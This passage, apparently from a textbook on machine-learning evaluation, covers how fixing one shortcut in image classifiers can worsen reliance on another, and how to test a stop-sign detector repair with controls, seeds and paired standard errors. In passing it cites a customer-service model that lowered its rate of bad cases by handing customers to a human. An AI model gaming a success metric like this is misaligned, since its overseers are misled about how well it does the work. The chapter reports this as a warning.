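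A repair can also make a model rely more on a different irrelevant feature. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the vehicles have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a truck. The background and the object are both *shortcuts*, spurious correlations that a network can use instead of the vehicle's shape.

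The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network loses when one or both clues point to the wrong answer. The repairs either retrained the last layer on balanced groups or reweighted the training data toward the groups with the highest loss.

| Repair | Shortcut labels used | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
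| Last layer | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer | object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Reweighting | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Reweighting | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Reweighting | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Every repair that addressed only one shortcut made the network do worse when the other shortcut was misleading. Reweighting by object nearly eliminated the problem with objects but doubled the loss from misleading backgrounds. Using labels for both shortcuts helped on every measure in the table, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

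Alavi explains this pattern with a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength, and the model is right when the following sum is positive:

margin = strength of the relevant feature + strengths of the shortcuts that point to the right answer − strengths of the shortcuts that point to the wrong one

Suppose the vehicle's shape has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. A city car on a city street beside a cow gets 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the model is right. If a developer removes the model's reliance on backgrounds, the sum falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the model is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the cow. The repair still improves the worst case, in which both clues are misleading, by raising the sum from −3.5 to −0.5. In the table, too, every repair reduced the loss when both clues were misleading.

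Real networks are not linear, but Alavi found the same effect in the bird pictures. Removing the reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose both times, so a developer who reported only that figure would have missed the harm. Alavi therefore recommends reporting accuracy for every group.

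That is possible only for groups that someone has thought to test. Many cartons in ImageNet's training pictures carry a watermark in Chinese, but none of the cartons in the validation set do, so ordinary testing could not reveal that classifiers rely on it. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also report that training a network to rely less on texture or on backgrounds made it rely more on the watermark. The evidence for this is weak, because the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of only three pictures among the 50 cartons in the validation set.

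### Designing the test

The engineer can plan the test of the stop-sign repair in five steps.

1. **Fix the criterion before training anything.** The company requires at least 5 points fewer misses on covered signs than a control repair achieves, and it sets a limit on how much worse the detector may become elsewhere. Both parts are necessary. The customer-service model with the low rate of bad cases, for example, had learned to hand customers over to a human.
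2. **Collect fresh cases.** Nobody may have used them to find the weakness, choose the repair or train a detector. Pictures from the same drive as a training picture don't count as fresh, because they may be nearly identical.
3. **Train a control of the same size.** One detector gets 500 new pictures of covered signs and another gets 500 random new pictures, with the same training settings.
4. **Repeat the training with several seeds.** A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A developer of self-driving cars told Nguyen and colleagues that the same model trained repeatedly on the same data can give different results, which makes it hard to know whether a bug is really fixed.
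5. **Run a regression test.** This checks whether the repair has damaged cases that the detector used to handle well, here stop signs in full view.

### Reading the result

In the invented example, the original detector misses 300 of 1,000 new covered signs, the same 30% as in the editing test. Adding 500 random pictures to its training data reduces the misses to 280, while adding 500 covered signs instead reduces them to 160.

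The repair therefore beats the control by 12 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 1,000 + 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, so the true advantage is probably between 8 and 16 points. It meets the company's criterion easily. The random pictures reduced misses by only 2 points, with a standard error of 2, so they may not have helped at all.

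On 1,000 uncovered signs, misses rise from 70 to 80 after the repair. This is a rise of 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.2 points by the same formula, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 3.3. The repair may have done no harm, or it may have raised the miss rate from 7% to about 10%, so it would be a mistake to report only that the test found no significant damage.

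The calculation treats the two results as if they came from different pictures, but both detectors processed the same 1,000. As in the editing test, a paired comparison is more precise, and it depends only on the signs on which the detectors disagree:

standard error = √(newly missed + newly found − (newly missed − newly found)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The totals of 70 and 80 are compatible with very different counts.

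| Newly missed | Newly found | Rise in miss rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 point | 0.4 points | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 40 | 30 | 1 point | 0.8 points | −0.6 to 2.6 |

In the first case, the new detector is almost certainly worse on uncovered signs. In the second, the result is still inconclusive, although the interval is narrower than before. The comparison also gives the engineer a short list of newly missed signs to inspect. If these signs have something in common, the repair may have created a new error slice.

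Even a result of 12 against 2 applies only to the two detectors compared. The company needs that comparison before it releases one of them, but it doesn't show that adding covered signs causes the damage. Suppose the engineer retrains on the original data with five seeds, and the resulting detectors miss 64, 70, 73, 78 and 81 of the uncovered signs. Five detectors trained with the covered signs added miss 71, 75, 80, 82 and 86. The average rises from 73 to 79, but the number of misses varies so much between seeds that the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 fewer misses to 15 more.

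Whether a rise of 1 point matters depends on how common covered signs are. In the original test set, about 2% of signs were covered. If every miss is equally serious and the rise is real, the repair makes the detector slightly worse overall:

before: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 7% ≈ 7.5%

after: 0.02 × 16% + 0.98 × 8% ≈ 8.2%

In the snowier country, where 12% of signs are covered, the same detector lowers the miss rate from 9.8% to 9.0%. The two effects cancel out when one sign in 15 is covered.

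This also shows how large the regression test should be. With 2% of signs covered, a rise of 0.3 points on the uncovered signs would cancel the benefit. Even if the repair does no harm, the engineer would need roughly 6,600 uncovered signs to rule out such a rise at the rate of disagreement between detectors in the table's first row, and about 33,000 at the rate in the second. Until someone runs that test, the company has a good case for using the new detector in the snowier country, but not everywhere.
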